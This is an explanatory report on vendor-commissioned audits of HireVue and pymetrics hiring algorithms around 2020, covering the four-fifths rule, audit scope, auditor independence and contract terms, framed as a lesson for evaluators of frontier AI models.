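# Audits of hiring algorithms commissioned by their vendors, and what they teach about evaluators chosen by AI developers

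## Hiring algorithms and the demand for audits, up to 2020

An algorithmic audit examines decision-making software, usually to find out whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. Such audits became a selling point in the American hiring industry around 2020, when two vendors of screening software, HireVue and pymetrics, paid outsiders to audit their algorithms and publicly cited the results. The vendors had picked their own auditors, and critics disputed the value of the results. Developers of frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now pick many of the outside organisations that test their models, and the dispute has returned with higher stakes.

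Hiring has roughly four stages: an employer finds candidates, screens them, interviews those who remain and chooses whom to hire. HireVue and pymetrics both worked on screening, which eliminates most candidates. A screening algorithm is often trained on data about an employer's current staff. As Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains, the vendor collects this data together with some measure of how well the employees do their jobs. A machine-learning program finds the patterns that go with good performance, and the resulting model scores applicants on them.

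### What HireVue and pymetrics sold

HireVue, a company in Utah, sold software for recorded video interviews. Candidates answered a standard set of questions on camera, and the employer could have its own staff watch the recordings or have an algorithm score them. The algorithmic scoring drew nearly all the criticism, but HireVue's chief executive told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that only about 20% of customers used it. HireVue also sold games and written questions. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company built some assessments from a client's own data and sold others ready-made. An audit's finding about one ready-made test may therefore not hold for a model that HireVue built for a particular employer.

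pymetrics, a New York startup, relied on games. The fullest public description of its method is by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a paper that four auditors from Northeastern University wrote jointly with four pymetrics employees. Applicants played twelve short games adapted from psychological studies. Nobody won or lost; the software recorded how people played and turned the record into 64 numerical features.

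To build a model for a job, pymetrics typically had 50 to 100 of the client's successful employees in that job play the same games. It then drew a sample of players from its own database, chosen to resemble the likely applicants. It used a support vector machine (a standard statistical method that finds a boundary between two labelled groups) to identify what distinguished the employees from this sample. Applicants who played like the employees scored high. The model sorted applicants into "Highly Recommended", "Recommended" and "Not Recommended", and the client could add its own filters before inviting anyone to an interview.

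Both products therefore depended on somebody's earlier judgement of who was good at the job. Raghavan and colleagues point out that an employer has no data on how the people it rejected would have performed, and that performance reviews can be biased against minorities. If they are, a model that reproduces the reviews accurately also reproduces their bias.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

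Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. One form of discrimination, disparate treatment, is treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Vendors usually avoid it by keeping race and sex out of a model's inputs. A second form, disparate impact or adverse impact, arises when a procedure that looks neutral passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Removing race and sex from the inputs does not prevent this, because other inputs can correlate with them. An example from Brookings is a résumé model that rewards playing lacrosse, a sport that affluent white men are more likely to have played.

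To decide when a gap is large enough to matter, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The text, which EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010) reproduces, has agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group that does best. (The EEOC is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII.) A rate below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest rate will generally count as evidence of adverse impact. The comparison yields a single number, the impact ratio:

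impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 60 men and 42 women pass. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, and the test fails the rule.

The table shows what happens when only the cut-off changes, while the test, the people and their scores stay the same. It assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with the women's average a little under half a standard deviation below the men's. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds generally for curves of this shape.

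| Cut-off score | Men who pass, of 100 | Women who pass, of 100 | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 16 | 0.53 | fails |
| Middle | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | fails |
| Low | 80 | 65 | 0.81 | passes |

A low cut-off lets most people in both groups through, so the two rates are close. A high one selects only from the far end of the curves, where a modest difference in average scores produces a large difference in the numbers selected. The model is the same in all three rows, so whoever picks the cut-off influences whether the model passes, and an employer can learn little from a ratio published without its cut-off.

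pymetrics had to deal with this in practice. Its tiers usually began at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the score, but clients could have them moved. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company searched for fair combinations of features at the 70th percentile and then tested the finished model at both. Passing twice is harder than passing once. It still doesn't settle what the ratio would be for a client who wanted only the top tenth of applicants.

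Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the ratio can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that fails may not count if it rests on a handful of people. An employer whose hiring test fails the ratio can still defend it in court by showing that it is valid, meaning that it measures or predicts something the job requires. The person suing can answer that another procedure would have served the employer as well with less adverse impact.

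The ratio does not measure accuracy. A model could identify good male candidates very well, do no better than chance with women, and still pass both groups at equal rates. Specialists call this differential validity. Manish Raghavan, the 2019 survey's lead author, told Ray (2019), in *As Algorithms Battle Biases, Researchers Say Hiring Software Must Be More Than*, that an employer could end up with the strongest male applicants but only "a merely random sample" of the female ones. If the women then do worse in the job, a test that seemed fair will have helped to confirm a stereotype.

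The rule's federal standing has since weakened. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The opinion does not change the statute, and people can still bring private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In 2020, though, vendors built their tools to meet the four-fifths threshold, and auditors checked whether they did.

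### Kinds of audit, and where a company can influence one

A company's own employees can audit its software. They see everything and may catch a problem before release, but they answer to the company. At the other extreme, outsiders can test a product without the company's consent, and often without its knowledge, because a company that knows about a test can prepare for it. Researchers have audited search engines, online shops and job boards this way.

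That second method is hard to apply to hiring models, because vendors keep the models and the employee data behind them private, and a rejected applicant may never learn the score. An outsider needs permission to inspect one. When outsiders carry out an audit with inside access that the company has agreed to give, Wilson and colleagues call it a cooperative audit. This report uses "commissioned audit" for the broader case in which the company chose the auditor, gave the auditor access and usually paid for the work.

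A company that consents to an audit can influence it at four points. One is the choice of auditor and the terms of payment. An auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the company, and a fee that depended on the findings would be worse. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports that the Northeastern team that audited pymetrics in 2020 tried to limit this problem by taking the money as a grant to the university, paid in full in advance.

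A vendor can influence an audit through its scope, meaning the products, questions, data and period it covers and the standard it applies. A company can get a good result honestly by having an auditor check something it does well. HireVue, which underwent audits in 2020, told The Markup for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that its auditor, the consultancy ORCAA, had asked to focus on a single use case and that the two had chosen it together. There are good reasons to work from one concrete case, but the arrangement gave HireVue a say in what ORCAA examined.

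The company also controls access to code, documents, data and staff. An auditor who receives a "representative" dataset must either find a way to check that it is representative or take the company's word. The final issue is publication, which includes who may release the findings, when, and with what removed. The Northeastern team kept the right to publish whatever it found, apart from proprietary material, and its public report has a gap where the account of model training was removed at pymetrics's request.

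An auditor can be independent in one of these respects but not in the others. For example, an unpaid auditor may see almost nothing of the system, while a paid one may be able to read the source code and publish freely.

### Why vendors wanted auditors by 2019

Under Title VII, the employer, not the software vendor, is ultimately legally responsible for a hiring decision. An employer who buys a screening tool takes on a risk that it can't easily inspect, so the vendor has good reason to offer reassurance. To find out what reassurance vendors offered, Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 recruiting companies, mostly from a list of well-funded startups, and narrowed them to 18 vendors that sold algorithmic screening tests and had English-language websites. In April 2019 they reviewed everything on those sites, including white papers and recorded webinars.

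Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias. Only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in connection with their own tests, and three named the four-fifths rule: HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire. HireVue advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment", but the researchers found no information about validation on its site. pymetrics offered a small case study.

The two companies disclosed more about bias. Both described testing a model for adverse impact, removing or reducing the weight of features that correlated strongly with race or sex, and testing again. They said this reduced accuracy only slightly. pymetrics had also published the code for its bias test. This was much more than most of the industry disclosed, but a reader of the websites could not confirm that the companies did what they described, or that their hiring assessments predicted who would do the job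 well. The survey cannot show what any vendor did in private.

Senators Kamala Harris, Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren also wrote to the EEOC about facial analysis in hiring tests, and Illinois passed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews.

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. EPIC's *In re HireVue* summarises two charges, the first of which was deception. HireVue said that it did not use facial recognition, yet it analysed candidates' facial expressions, which by its own account made up 10% to 30% of a score. EPIC counted this as facial recognition under a broad definition from the commission, which includes software that reads expression or emotion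 from the geometry of a face. HireVue's fuller statement, quoted in the complaint, ended with the words "for identity recognition purposes". If that phrase qualifies the whole sentence, HireVue was denying only that it identified people by their faces, and the denial could be true. A candidate reading it before an interview might easily have thought that HireVue did not analyse faces at all.

EPIC also accused HireVue of unfairness. More than 700 employers used HireVue's assessments, and EPIC argued that candidates could be rejected because of a secret calculation without seeing their scores, learning the logic or having any real chance to opt out. It also called the algorithms "unproven". HireVue maintained that it had done nothing illegal.

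HireVue's own later figures gave some support to critics who questioned the value of its facial data. Its chief data scientist told Kahn in 2021 that nonverbal data had typically added about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These numbers don't contradict the earlier 10% to 30%, which was a share of the candidate's score and not a gain in prediction. Together, the figures suggest that facial expressions could change a candidate's score a good deal while adding very little to the model's predictive power.

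A favourable report from an outsider could partly answer both of EPIC's criticisms. By late December 2019, HireVue had told Ray that it was selecting an independent third-party auditor to review its technology. pymetrics was further along. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, said the company was in final discussions with an outside expert and planned to publish results by summer 2020. Polli called the four-fifths rule a "minimum standard" and said that most common hiring practices fail it. In the same article, Raghavan wanted to know how the public could have confidence "that these methods actually work". That is a question about validity, which an audit of impact ratios would not settle.

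## HireVue's two audits, 2020

HireVue hired two auditors in 2020. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, examined fairness and bias. Landers Workforce Science, the firm of the psychologist Richard Landers, examined whether HireVue built its assessments to the standards of his profession, which call for evidence of validity. Both worked mainly from what HireVue told and showed them, and neither described running its own tests on HireVue's data.

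### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020 and dated its report December 15. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered only the use of HireVue's pre-built assessments to hire people at the start of their careers, including students on college campuses. Algorithms turned candidates' video answers and game results into scores for eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability, and these scores were used to rank the candidates. The employer invited those at the top to an in-person interview, rejected those at the bottom and had a person review the rest.

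ORCAA left out custom assessments, which HireVue built around a client's own measures, such as sales or performance reviews. This was a big omission because those models are the most exposed to bias in an employer's records. The pre-built models learned instead from scores given by raters whom HireVue had trained.

ORCAA and HireVue described the choice of use case differently. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" one, because hard cases are more informative, and warned that the result was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the use case was "representative" and overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. Zuloaga's *Industry leadership* (2021), a post on the company's blog, called it representative, complex and challenging. A case can be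 all three, but a customer who wanted to extend the result to other HireVue products needed it to be representative, which ORCAA had not confirmed.

ORCAA also took a narrow view of validity. It concluded that the algorithms gave candidates the same scores that trained human raters or established psychometric tests would have given them, but it did not examine whether high scorers went on to do the job better.

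### The four steps

ORCAA first defined the use case and read background documents from HireVue. It then interviewed stakeholders, asking each, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" It spoke to data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff at HireVue. It also spoke to a client, a researcher on AI fairness, two organisations representing minority candidates (Jopwell and re:work) and one representing neuro-atypical candidates (Integrate Advisors).

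Kahn and The Markup both reported, based on Zuloaga's account, that ORCAA consulted job seekers, but ORCAA's own list includes only organisations that spoke for them. One of these, Integrate Advisors, had reviewed HireVue's interview questions before the audit, so it already had a working relationship with the company when ORCAA interviewed it.

In the third step, ORCAA entered the answers in what it calls an ethical matrix, a grid with stakeholders on one axis and their concerns on the other. ORCAA and HireVue went through the grid together to decide which concerns were most pressing. They looked for anything that would be an "existential threat" to the algorithm or a dealbreaker for a group of stakeholders. ORCAA published the main concerns but not the grid.

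Finally, ORCAA met HireVue's specialists, read their documentation on building and testing models, and listed remedies for each priority concern. Of the 20 published entries with a status, HireVue had finished or begun six before the audit and had completed four since. The other ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA stated that it had relied on HireVue for these statuses and had "not independently validated" the fixes.

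*Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), O'Neil's later statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, describes the method more fully. It says the third step should include measuring the concerns, since an auditor often can't tell from an interview whether a feared problem is real or how large it is. In the HireVue audit, HireVue did the measuring itself. The Markup reported that ORCAA did not examine the models' code or training data. Zuloaga said that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access in any way and that ORCAA's approach focused on how the algorithm affected stakeholders. O'Neil said she could not comment on the audit.

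### What the interviews led to

The most concrete finding concerned very short answers. If a candidate was inaudible or said almost nothing, HireVue's software left the video for a human to score, a step HireVue called thresholding. This happened to about 5% of videos. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates more often gave answers such as "I don't know". HireVue confirmed that its training data included enough short answers for the algorithm to score them accurately. It then had the algorithm score them too, and the gap in thresholding rates closed.

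It is much less clear whether this helped the candidates. HireVue had introduced thresholding because it worried that algorithmic scoring of thin answers would disadvantage some groups. The fix returned those answers to the algorithm, which presumably gives "I don't know" a low score. ORCAA reported that the groups' thresholding rates were now equal, but not how their scores or chances of getting an interview had changed. A planned follow-up prompt, "Could you say more?", might have helped the candidates more.

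HireVue's work on accents was unfinished. It had compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents, and ORCAA did not report the result of the comparison. This mattered because HireVue's models scored interviews partly from transcripts, so a transcription error could change a candidate's score. In March 2020, just before the audit began, Stanford News (2020) reported that five leading speech-recognition programs made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones.

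HireVue changed its transcription supplier the following year. Zuloaga's *The latest leap in Hirevue’s assessment technology* (2021) reported that the new service had single-digit word error rates and did well on a variety of accents, but gave no figures by accent. Better evidence comes from a study outside the company, *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025), which ran two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, through several transcription methods and trained scoring models on the transcripts. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly every comparison by first language, race and sex, but this produced no meaningful bias in the interview scores. That is reassuring about the general technique, but the study did not test HireVue's own models.

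It also gives little information about less common kinds of speech. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns a Deaf Indigenous woman with a deaf accent whom the software company Intuit turned down for a manager's position. She alleges that HireVue's tool could not accurately transcribe her speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025).

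HireVue's best-known change, ending facial analysis, came from internal research rather than the audit. The research found that facial analysis no longer added much to the analysis of language, and HireVue stopped using it in March 2020, as Maurer reported in *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* (2021). ORCAA listed the phase-out as begun before the audit and still under way. HireVue was removing visual features from existing models only at each model's annual review, so some candidates may still have had their facial movements scored at the end of 2020.

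Stakeholders also asked about people who never finish an assessment. HireVue searched its historical data and found "suggestive evidence" that some groups were more likely to give up partway. It had no data on people who dropped out before starting. Zuloaga told Kahn that some groups may be less comfortable being interviewed by software, which could leave a hidden selection bias in all of HireVue's data. An impact ratio based on completed assessments cannot detect this bias. If a test drives away half the candidates in one group but passes the rest at the same rate as other groups, the ratio will show no disparity.

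This is the best argument for ORCAA's method. An auditor who started from a file of scores would have had no record of the people who gave up, and might well have assumed that referral to a human scorer was harmless. O'Neil starts by asking "For whom could this fail?", and she argues that the usual measures (accuracy, efficiency and profit) are often the priorities of whoever deploys the system. Asking this question at HireVue revealed problems that a four-fifths rule check would have missed.

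The method is much better at finding problems than at showing how serious they are or whether a company has solved them. ORCAA nevertheless concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and that it had found no operational risks for clients. It added that seeking an audit voluntarily, "and acting on the findings", was evidence that HireVue cared about fairness, though it acknowledged in the same closing section that it had not checked whether HireVue had acted.

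### HireVue's rule for releasing a model

ORCAA also described the procedure HireVue already used before the audit to decide whether a model was fair enough to release. HireVue looked at the size of the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, and at how likely the gap was to be due to chance.

To judge the size of a gap, HireVue started with the impact ratio. A ratio above 0.8, with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, meant no evidence of a practically significant gap. A ratio below 0.8 was inconclusive if the sample was small. It was also inconclusive if the ratio was only slightly below 0.8, the odds ratio was between 0.7 and 1.4, and Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions, was under 0.2. Anything else was evidence of adverse impact. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, HireVue used a z-test at the 5% level, which flags a gap if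 chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20.

HireVue withheld a model only if the gap was significant on both counts. If the evidence was inconclusive or partial, the company advised clients not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone, and worked to reduce the gap or collect more data. The table applies the rule to three invented cases. ORCAA did not define "partial" evidence; in the table, it means significance on only one count.

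| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z-test | HireVue's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.75 | significant | withholds the model |
| 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 0.75 | not significant | advises against rejecting people with it |
| 600 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 | 0.85 | significant | advises against rejecting people with it |

On this reading, the rule is stricter than the plain four-fifths test in the third case, where the ratio is above 0.8 but the gap is too large to be chance. It is more lenient when it makes an exception for ratios slightly below 0.8. At an impact ratio of 0.79, the odds ratio stays within HireVue's limits only if fewer than about 38% of the leading group pass. The exception therefore applies mainly to selective employers, whose high cut-offs also tend to produce the worst impact ratios. In the middle category, candidates were protected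 only if the client followed HireVue's advice.

HireVue also removed inputs linked to race, gender or age, much as it had advertised in 2019, but only if they did little to predict the outcome. Its employees later described this technique in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023), using the example of managers who rate men lower than women. A model trained on those ratings may learn to reward the words "my husband", which have nothing to do with the job but suggest that the speaker is a woman. Removing such inputs narrowed the gaps between groups while keeping the models' predictive power. A newer method, which penalises group differences during training, worked better.

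### The Landers audit

Landers is an industrial-organisational psychologist, a specialist in areas such as hiring tests and job performance. He compared HireVue's methods with the federal Uniform Guidelines and with two sets of professional standards for testing. HireVue (2020) published his findings as an executive summary dated October 2020.

He began with HireVue's technical report and with meetings in which the company presented whatever it "deemed relevant to the audit". He then sent written questions, met several teams and asked about points that remained unclear. He also took the video interview and all the games himself, as an applicant would. He collected 983 pages of documentation and spent nine hours in meetings and nine reviewing material. He would have had to review about 109 pages per hour, too fast for close checking, but these hours exclude the final stage, when he read the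 last documents and wrote the report.

Landers sent HireVue a draft. The company suggested factual corrections and answered his remaining questions, and he revised the text using his professional judgement. Checking facts with the company can prevent mistakes, but readers cannot see what changed. By contrast, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication.

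His main conclusion was that the audit "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". He judged that HireVue met or exceeded industry standards and that the evidence it had collected generally justified its claims. He particularly praised its job analysis (the research into what a job requires) as more extensive than that of most similar companies he knew.

The summary also criticizes HireVue's methods, most importantly its use of human raters. HireVue trained people to watch recorded answers and rate them on a five-level scale from "Novice" to "Expert", then trained its algorithms to predict the average rating. If the raters disagree, the algorithm learns from noisy ratings. HireVue's technical report measured agreement with an index that few psychologists use, but Landers found a more familiar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, in a HireVue award submission. An alpha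 of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. HireVue's alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the competency. A published review of structured interviews had put typical reliability at 0.84.

Landers called this a potential weakness and offered an innocent explanation, which was that HireVue's numbers might describe ratings of single answers, while the published figure partly described whole interviews, which are easier to rate consistently. Later research makes the gap look smaller but does not remove it. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, most of them HireVue employees, reports an average reliability of 0.66 using a different statistic. It cites norms of 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 for interviewers who conduct separate interviews. HireVue's raters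 all watched the same recording, so the panel norm is the closer comparison.

HireVue also had no reliability data for its emotional-intelligence games and had not checked its game for impulse control against any existing measure of that trait. Its scale for emotional stability seemed to measure extraversion instead. Many of its validity estimates appeared to come from the same people whose data it had used to develop the scoring, which tends to make a test look better than it is. HireVue told Landers that an independent panel of eminent psychologists had approved two of its studies, but did not name the panel's members.

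Landers found no significant concerns about adverse impact in HireVue's tables for the video interviews. Those tables used a cut-off at the 34th percentile, which roughly two-thirds of candidates clear, so they provide little evidence about adverse impact at a more selective employer. Landers recommended a separate study of each customer's applicants.

### What a review of documents can establish

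An expert who reads a company's documentation can judge whether its procedures are sound and whether important evidence is missing. Landers did both, and his summary gives far more information about HireVue's weak points than the company's website did in 2019. A reviewer can also notice when a company's documents contradict each other or when it reports an unusual statistic instead of a standard one.

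But the reviewer can't tell whether the company followed its procedures for every model, or whether the numbers in its tables are correct. Landers acknowledged that his conclusions were "only as accurate as the information that was provided". For example, he repeated HireVue's claim that, across 20 studies, its scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and turnover, though he noted that HireVue had not described the outcomes in enough detail. When Liff and colleagues tested HireVue's general-purpose interview models on 1,124 people at five organisations, the correlation with performance was 0.24. This doesn't refute the earlier figure, which comes from different studies and probably different kinds of model. Still, a correlation of 0.47 accounts for about 22% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.24 for about 6%. A customer reading the 2020 summary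 could not have known which to expect.

The data on race raise a similar problem, because an impact ratio depends on knowing each candidate's group, and neither auditor explained how HireVue knew. For much of their later study, Liff and colleagues had no self-reported data, so they used software to predict race from video thumbnails, with a reported accuracy of 87%. If such errors are random, they mix the groups and make the gaps between them look smaller. HireVue may not have done this for the models audited in 2020, but an auditor would have had to ask for the underlying data to find out.

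The two audits therefore overlapped less than they seemed to, and neither made its own measurements from the candidates' data. ORCAA looked for harms but left HireVue to measure them, and Landers assessed HireVue's measurements without repeating them. Someone with access to the data could have recalculated the impact ratios at several cut-offs, compared scores before and after the change to short answers, and checked a sample of transcripts by accent. HireVue said it would have allowed ORCAA any access, so ORCAA may not have done this work because of its own method, rather than because the company restricted it.

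Both sets of findings also soon became outdated. By September 2021, nine months after HireVue published the ORCAA report, the company was introducing models that neither auditor had examined, with a new transcription service, a new language model and a new method of reducing bias. It had also stopped using tone of voice and pauses in new models. According to Zuloaga, the new models were on average almost 40% better at predicting the competency ratings.

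## The Northeastern University audit of pymetrics, 2020

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, led the audit of pymetrics. With two colleagues, they read the company's source code and ran the code on the company's data, which neither of HireVue's auditors described doing. They also put their contract online, so outsiders can check its terms.

### The contract

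Northeastern University and pymetrics signed a research agreement that ran from March 26 to July 31, 2020. The company agreed to pay $104,465 in three roughly equal instalments, due on signing, on April 30 and within 30 days of the end of July.

In the summary of their report, Wilson and colleagues wrote that all payments were "made up-front", but later they wrote that the money came in instalments during the project and that they had received all of it before they gave pymetrics the findings. The second description is exact. A third of the fee was not due until after the work had ended, but the contract gave the team another month to deliver its final report, and the report cites client data up to October 2020. pymetrics therefore paid before it had the findings, though not before the work, so it could not withhold money after seeing them.

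The money went to the university as a grant, which the team said added institutional oversight. But it still paid for the auditors' work, and *Algorithm Audits*, the web page where the team posted the contract, describes it as earmarked for them. Wilson had plenty of other funding, including $499,811 from the National Science Foundation for a three-year project that overlapped with the audit, according to *Funding*, his list of grants. An auditing firm with only a few clients would find it harder to risk upsetting one of them.

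The team knew that taking pymetrics's money would raise doubts about its objectivity, and it asked other academics for advice before agreeing. It gave two reasons for accepting. If people came to believe that only unpaid audits were objective, few academics or journalists could afford to do audits. Auditing is also skilled work, and graduate students did some of it, so an unpaid project would have exploited them. These are good reasons to pay auditors, but they don't show that the audited company should pay them. The team mentioned governments, foundations and endowments as neutral sources of money, where such money exists.

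Wilson also had to sign Pymetrics' *Non-Competition Agreement* before the project could begin. For six months after the project ended, he could not take a job with a competitor if the job would rely on confidential information from the audit, but he could still consult on algorithmic fairness. These terms are narrower than the team's own summary, that he would not work for any competitor, and they would hardly have kept him from auditing a rival.

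The confidentiality terms covered source code, data and internal manuals, and lapsed after three years. The team could use the data only for this audit and had to delete it within 24 hours of the end date. Such limits protect the people whose records auditors see, but deleting the data also meant that the auditors could not rerun their analysis if somebody later questioned a result.

The university got strong terms on publication, including "full and final editorial control", and pymetrics could not edit the report or block it over bad results. But pymetrics could review any publication 30 days ahead, to have proprietary material removed or look for anything patentable. If the findings were negative, it could use that time to start fixing the problems and have its efforts described in the published report.

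The auditors modelled this delay on cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw usually let the company repair it before they go public. But disclosing an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers, while disclosing bias in a hiring model mostly helps the people it rejects. The delay also benefited pymetrics, because the first public account of any problem would already include the company's response.

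pymetrics could name the university in an initial press release about the audit's existence and purpose, and use the release for marketing. If it shared the final report, it had to share all of it, unedited.

### What the team agreed not to question

Under the contract, pymetrics's system would count as fair if every model ready for deployment had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 by gender and by race, and if pymetrics did not deploy any model that it could not bring up to that level.

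Before starting, the team agreed to accept the company's use of the four-fifths rule to define fairness, the impact ratio to measure it, and the EEOC's categories of race, ethnicity and gender, since regulators had proposed the rule and the categories. It also accepted that pymetrics tested for bias after training a model instead of building fairness into the training, because the other ways of removing bias require the race and sex of everyone in the training data, which employers may be unwilling to hand over.

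The team also agreed not to look at combinations of race and sex, because the EEOC did not treat them as protected groups. According to the conference paper that Wilson and colleagues later wrote with pymetrics staff, pymetrics had been interested in examining these combinations but saw a risk that a company might invite a lawsuit by giving up some accuracy to meet a standard the regulations don't require.

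This omission matters because a model can pass separate tests for race and sex and still treat one combination of the two much worse. In the invented example below, 100 people from each of four groups apply. The model selects 60 white men, 60 white women and 60 Black men, but only 40 Black women.

| Group | Passes | Compared with | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 of 200 | men, 120 of 200 | 0.83 | passes |
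| Black applicants | 100 of 200 | white applicants, 120 of 200 | 0.83 | passes |
| Black women | 40 of 100 | each other combination, 60 of 100 | 0.67 | fails |

pymetrics's test made only the first two comparisons.

The auditors also wrote that, as computer scientists, they could not judge whether the games measured human capabilities, whether those capabilities mattered in a job, or whether some other test would do better. pymetrics gave them a confidential presentation of its validation results, and they encouraged the company to publish it. The audit therefore left open Raghavan's question from 2019 about whether these methods work.

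The audit also left out data privacy, security, a new set of numerical and logical games, and the annual check that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. It did not cover models customised for particular clients, for which pymetrics might drop some game features, change the groups it tested, or replace the four-fifths rule with a different criterion.

### Eight notebooks

pymetrics built each model in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results. A data scientist worked through a template: load and clean the data, search for a combination of game features that was both accurate and fair, adjust the best model if necessary, and package it for use. Shared modules of code did the main calculations.

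Pymetrics gave the team eight notebooks: the blank template, five that the company drew at random from client projects of the previous six months, one from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test, and one from a completed project, with its full data. The auditors spent most of their time on the last notebook. They did not explain who picked that project or why.

A random sample is much better than letting a company choose its best projects. But pymetrics drew the sample itself, and five projects is a small sample for a company that had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020. If one project in ten had departed from the standard process, a random sample of five would have missed all of them about 59% of the time.

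The team read the code to check whether it did what pymetrics's documents described. The code correctly calculated the impact ratio for seven groups: men, women, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white players, and players of two or more races. Race and sex were recorded only in what pymetrics called the bias group, a set of past players who had answered a demographic survey, which was separate from the training data. pymetrics ran each model on the bias group and compared the pass rates. All the completed notebooks except the heavily customised one used the code in the same way.

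### Trying to get a biased model through

The team then played the part of a dishonest client that wants to keep hiring the same kind of person and can send pymetrics any training data it likes. Such a client might have only white men play the games, or have one employee play 50 times and pass the results off as 50 people. The auditors created manipulated data and ran it through the notebook, but never got a biased model past the test. In some cases no model met the four-fifths rule, so the process stopped. In others, the software found a compliant model despite the data.

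The client supplies the training data, but pymetrics supplies the bias group, the data on which it tests the resulting model. Bad training data can therefore make a compliant model harder to find, but it can't change the test data. The experiments usefully confirmed that the notebook had no route around the test, but they were unlikely to show much more. A model trained on 50 copies of one employee could in principle also pass if it approved every group at similar rates, even if that employee was a poor guide to the job.

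A pymetrics employee could more easily get around the bias check. The software did not stop a data scientist from training a model and uploading it without running the check, and the production system did not repeat it. pymetrics relied on a manual review instead. The data scientist filled in a checklist of more than 100 questions, copied in the pass rate for each group, and explained in writing any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist.

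Wilson and colleagues judged that this gave "a reasonable level of assurance", because a careless mistake would have to get past two people and a deliberate one would require both to collude. That seems right as an assessment of the design. But the auditors did not report comparing completed checklists with the models, so their judgement is little evidence of how carefully people filled in the checklists. Two colleagues working to the same deadline can both approve a form without checking it properly, even if they don't collude.

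### Gaps in the game data

The auditors did their most detailed statistical work on missing data. Players sometimes skip a game or lose their connection, which leaves gaps in their records. pymetrics filled each gap with the median value among all players.

This could have distorted the bias test. Suppose the median reaction time in some game is 300 milliseconds, but players in one group typically take 340. If pymetrics fills in that group's missing values with 300, the group looks closer to everyone else than it really is. The effect grows with the number of missing values, and a test on the filled-in data could miss a real disparity.

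The bias group the team received contained 10,786 players, about a quarter of whom had at least one gap. Black players tended to have more gaps than others. Men and women also played differently, with significantly different distributions on 30% to 47% of the game features, depending on the statistical test. Both conditions for a distorted test were therefore met.

To test the median as a substitute for missing values, the auditors took the 8,120 players with complete records and deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random. They estimated the deleted values using seven methods and compared the estimates with the true values. The median was the least accurate, and the most accurate was a decision tree, which estimates a missing value from the player's other values.

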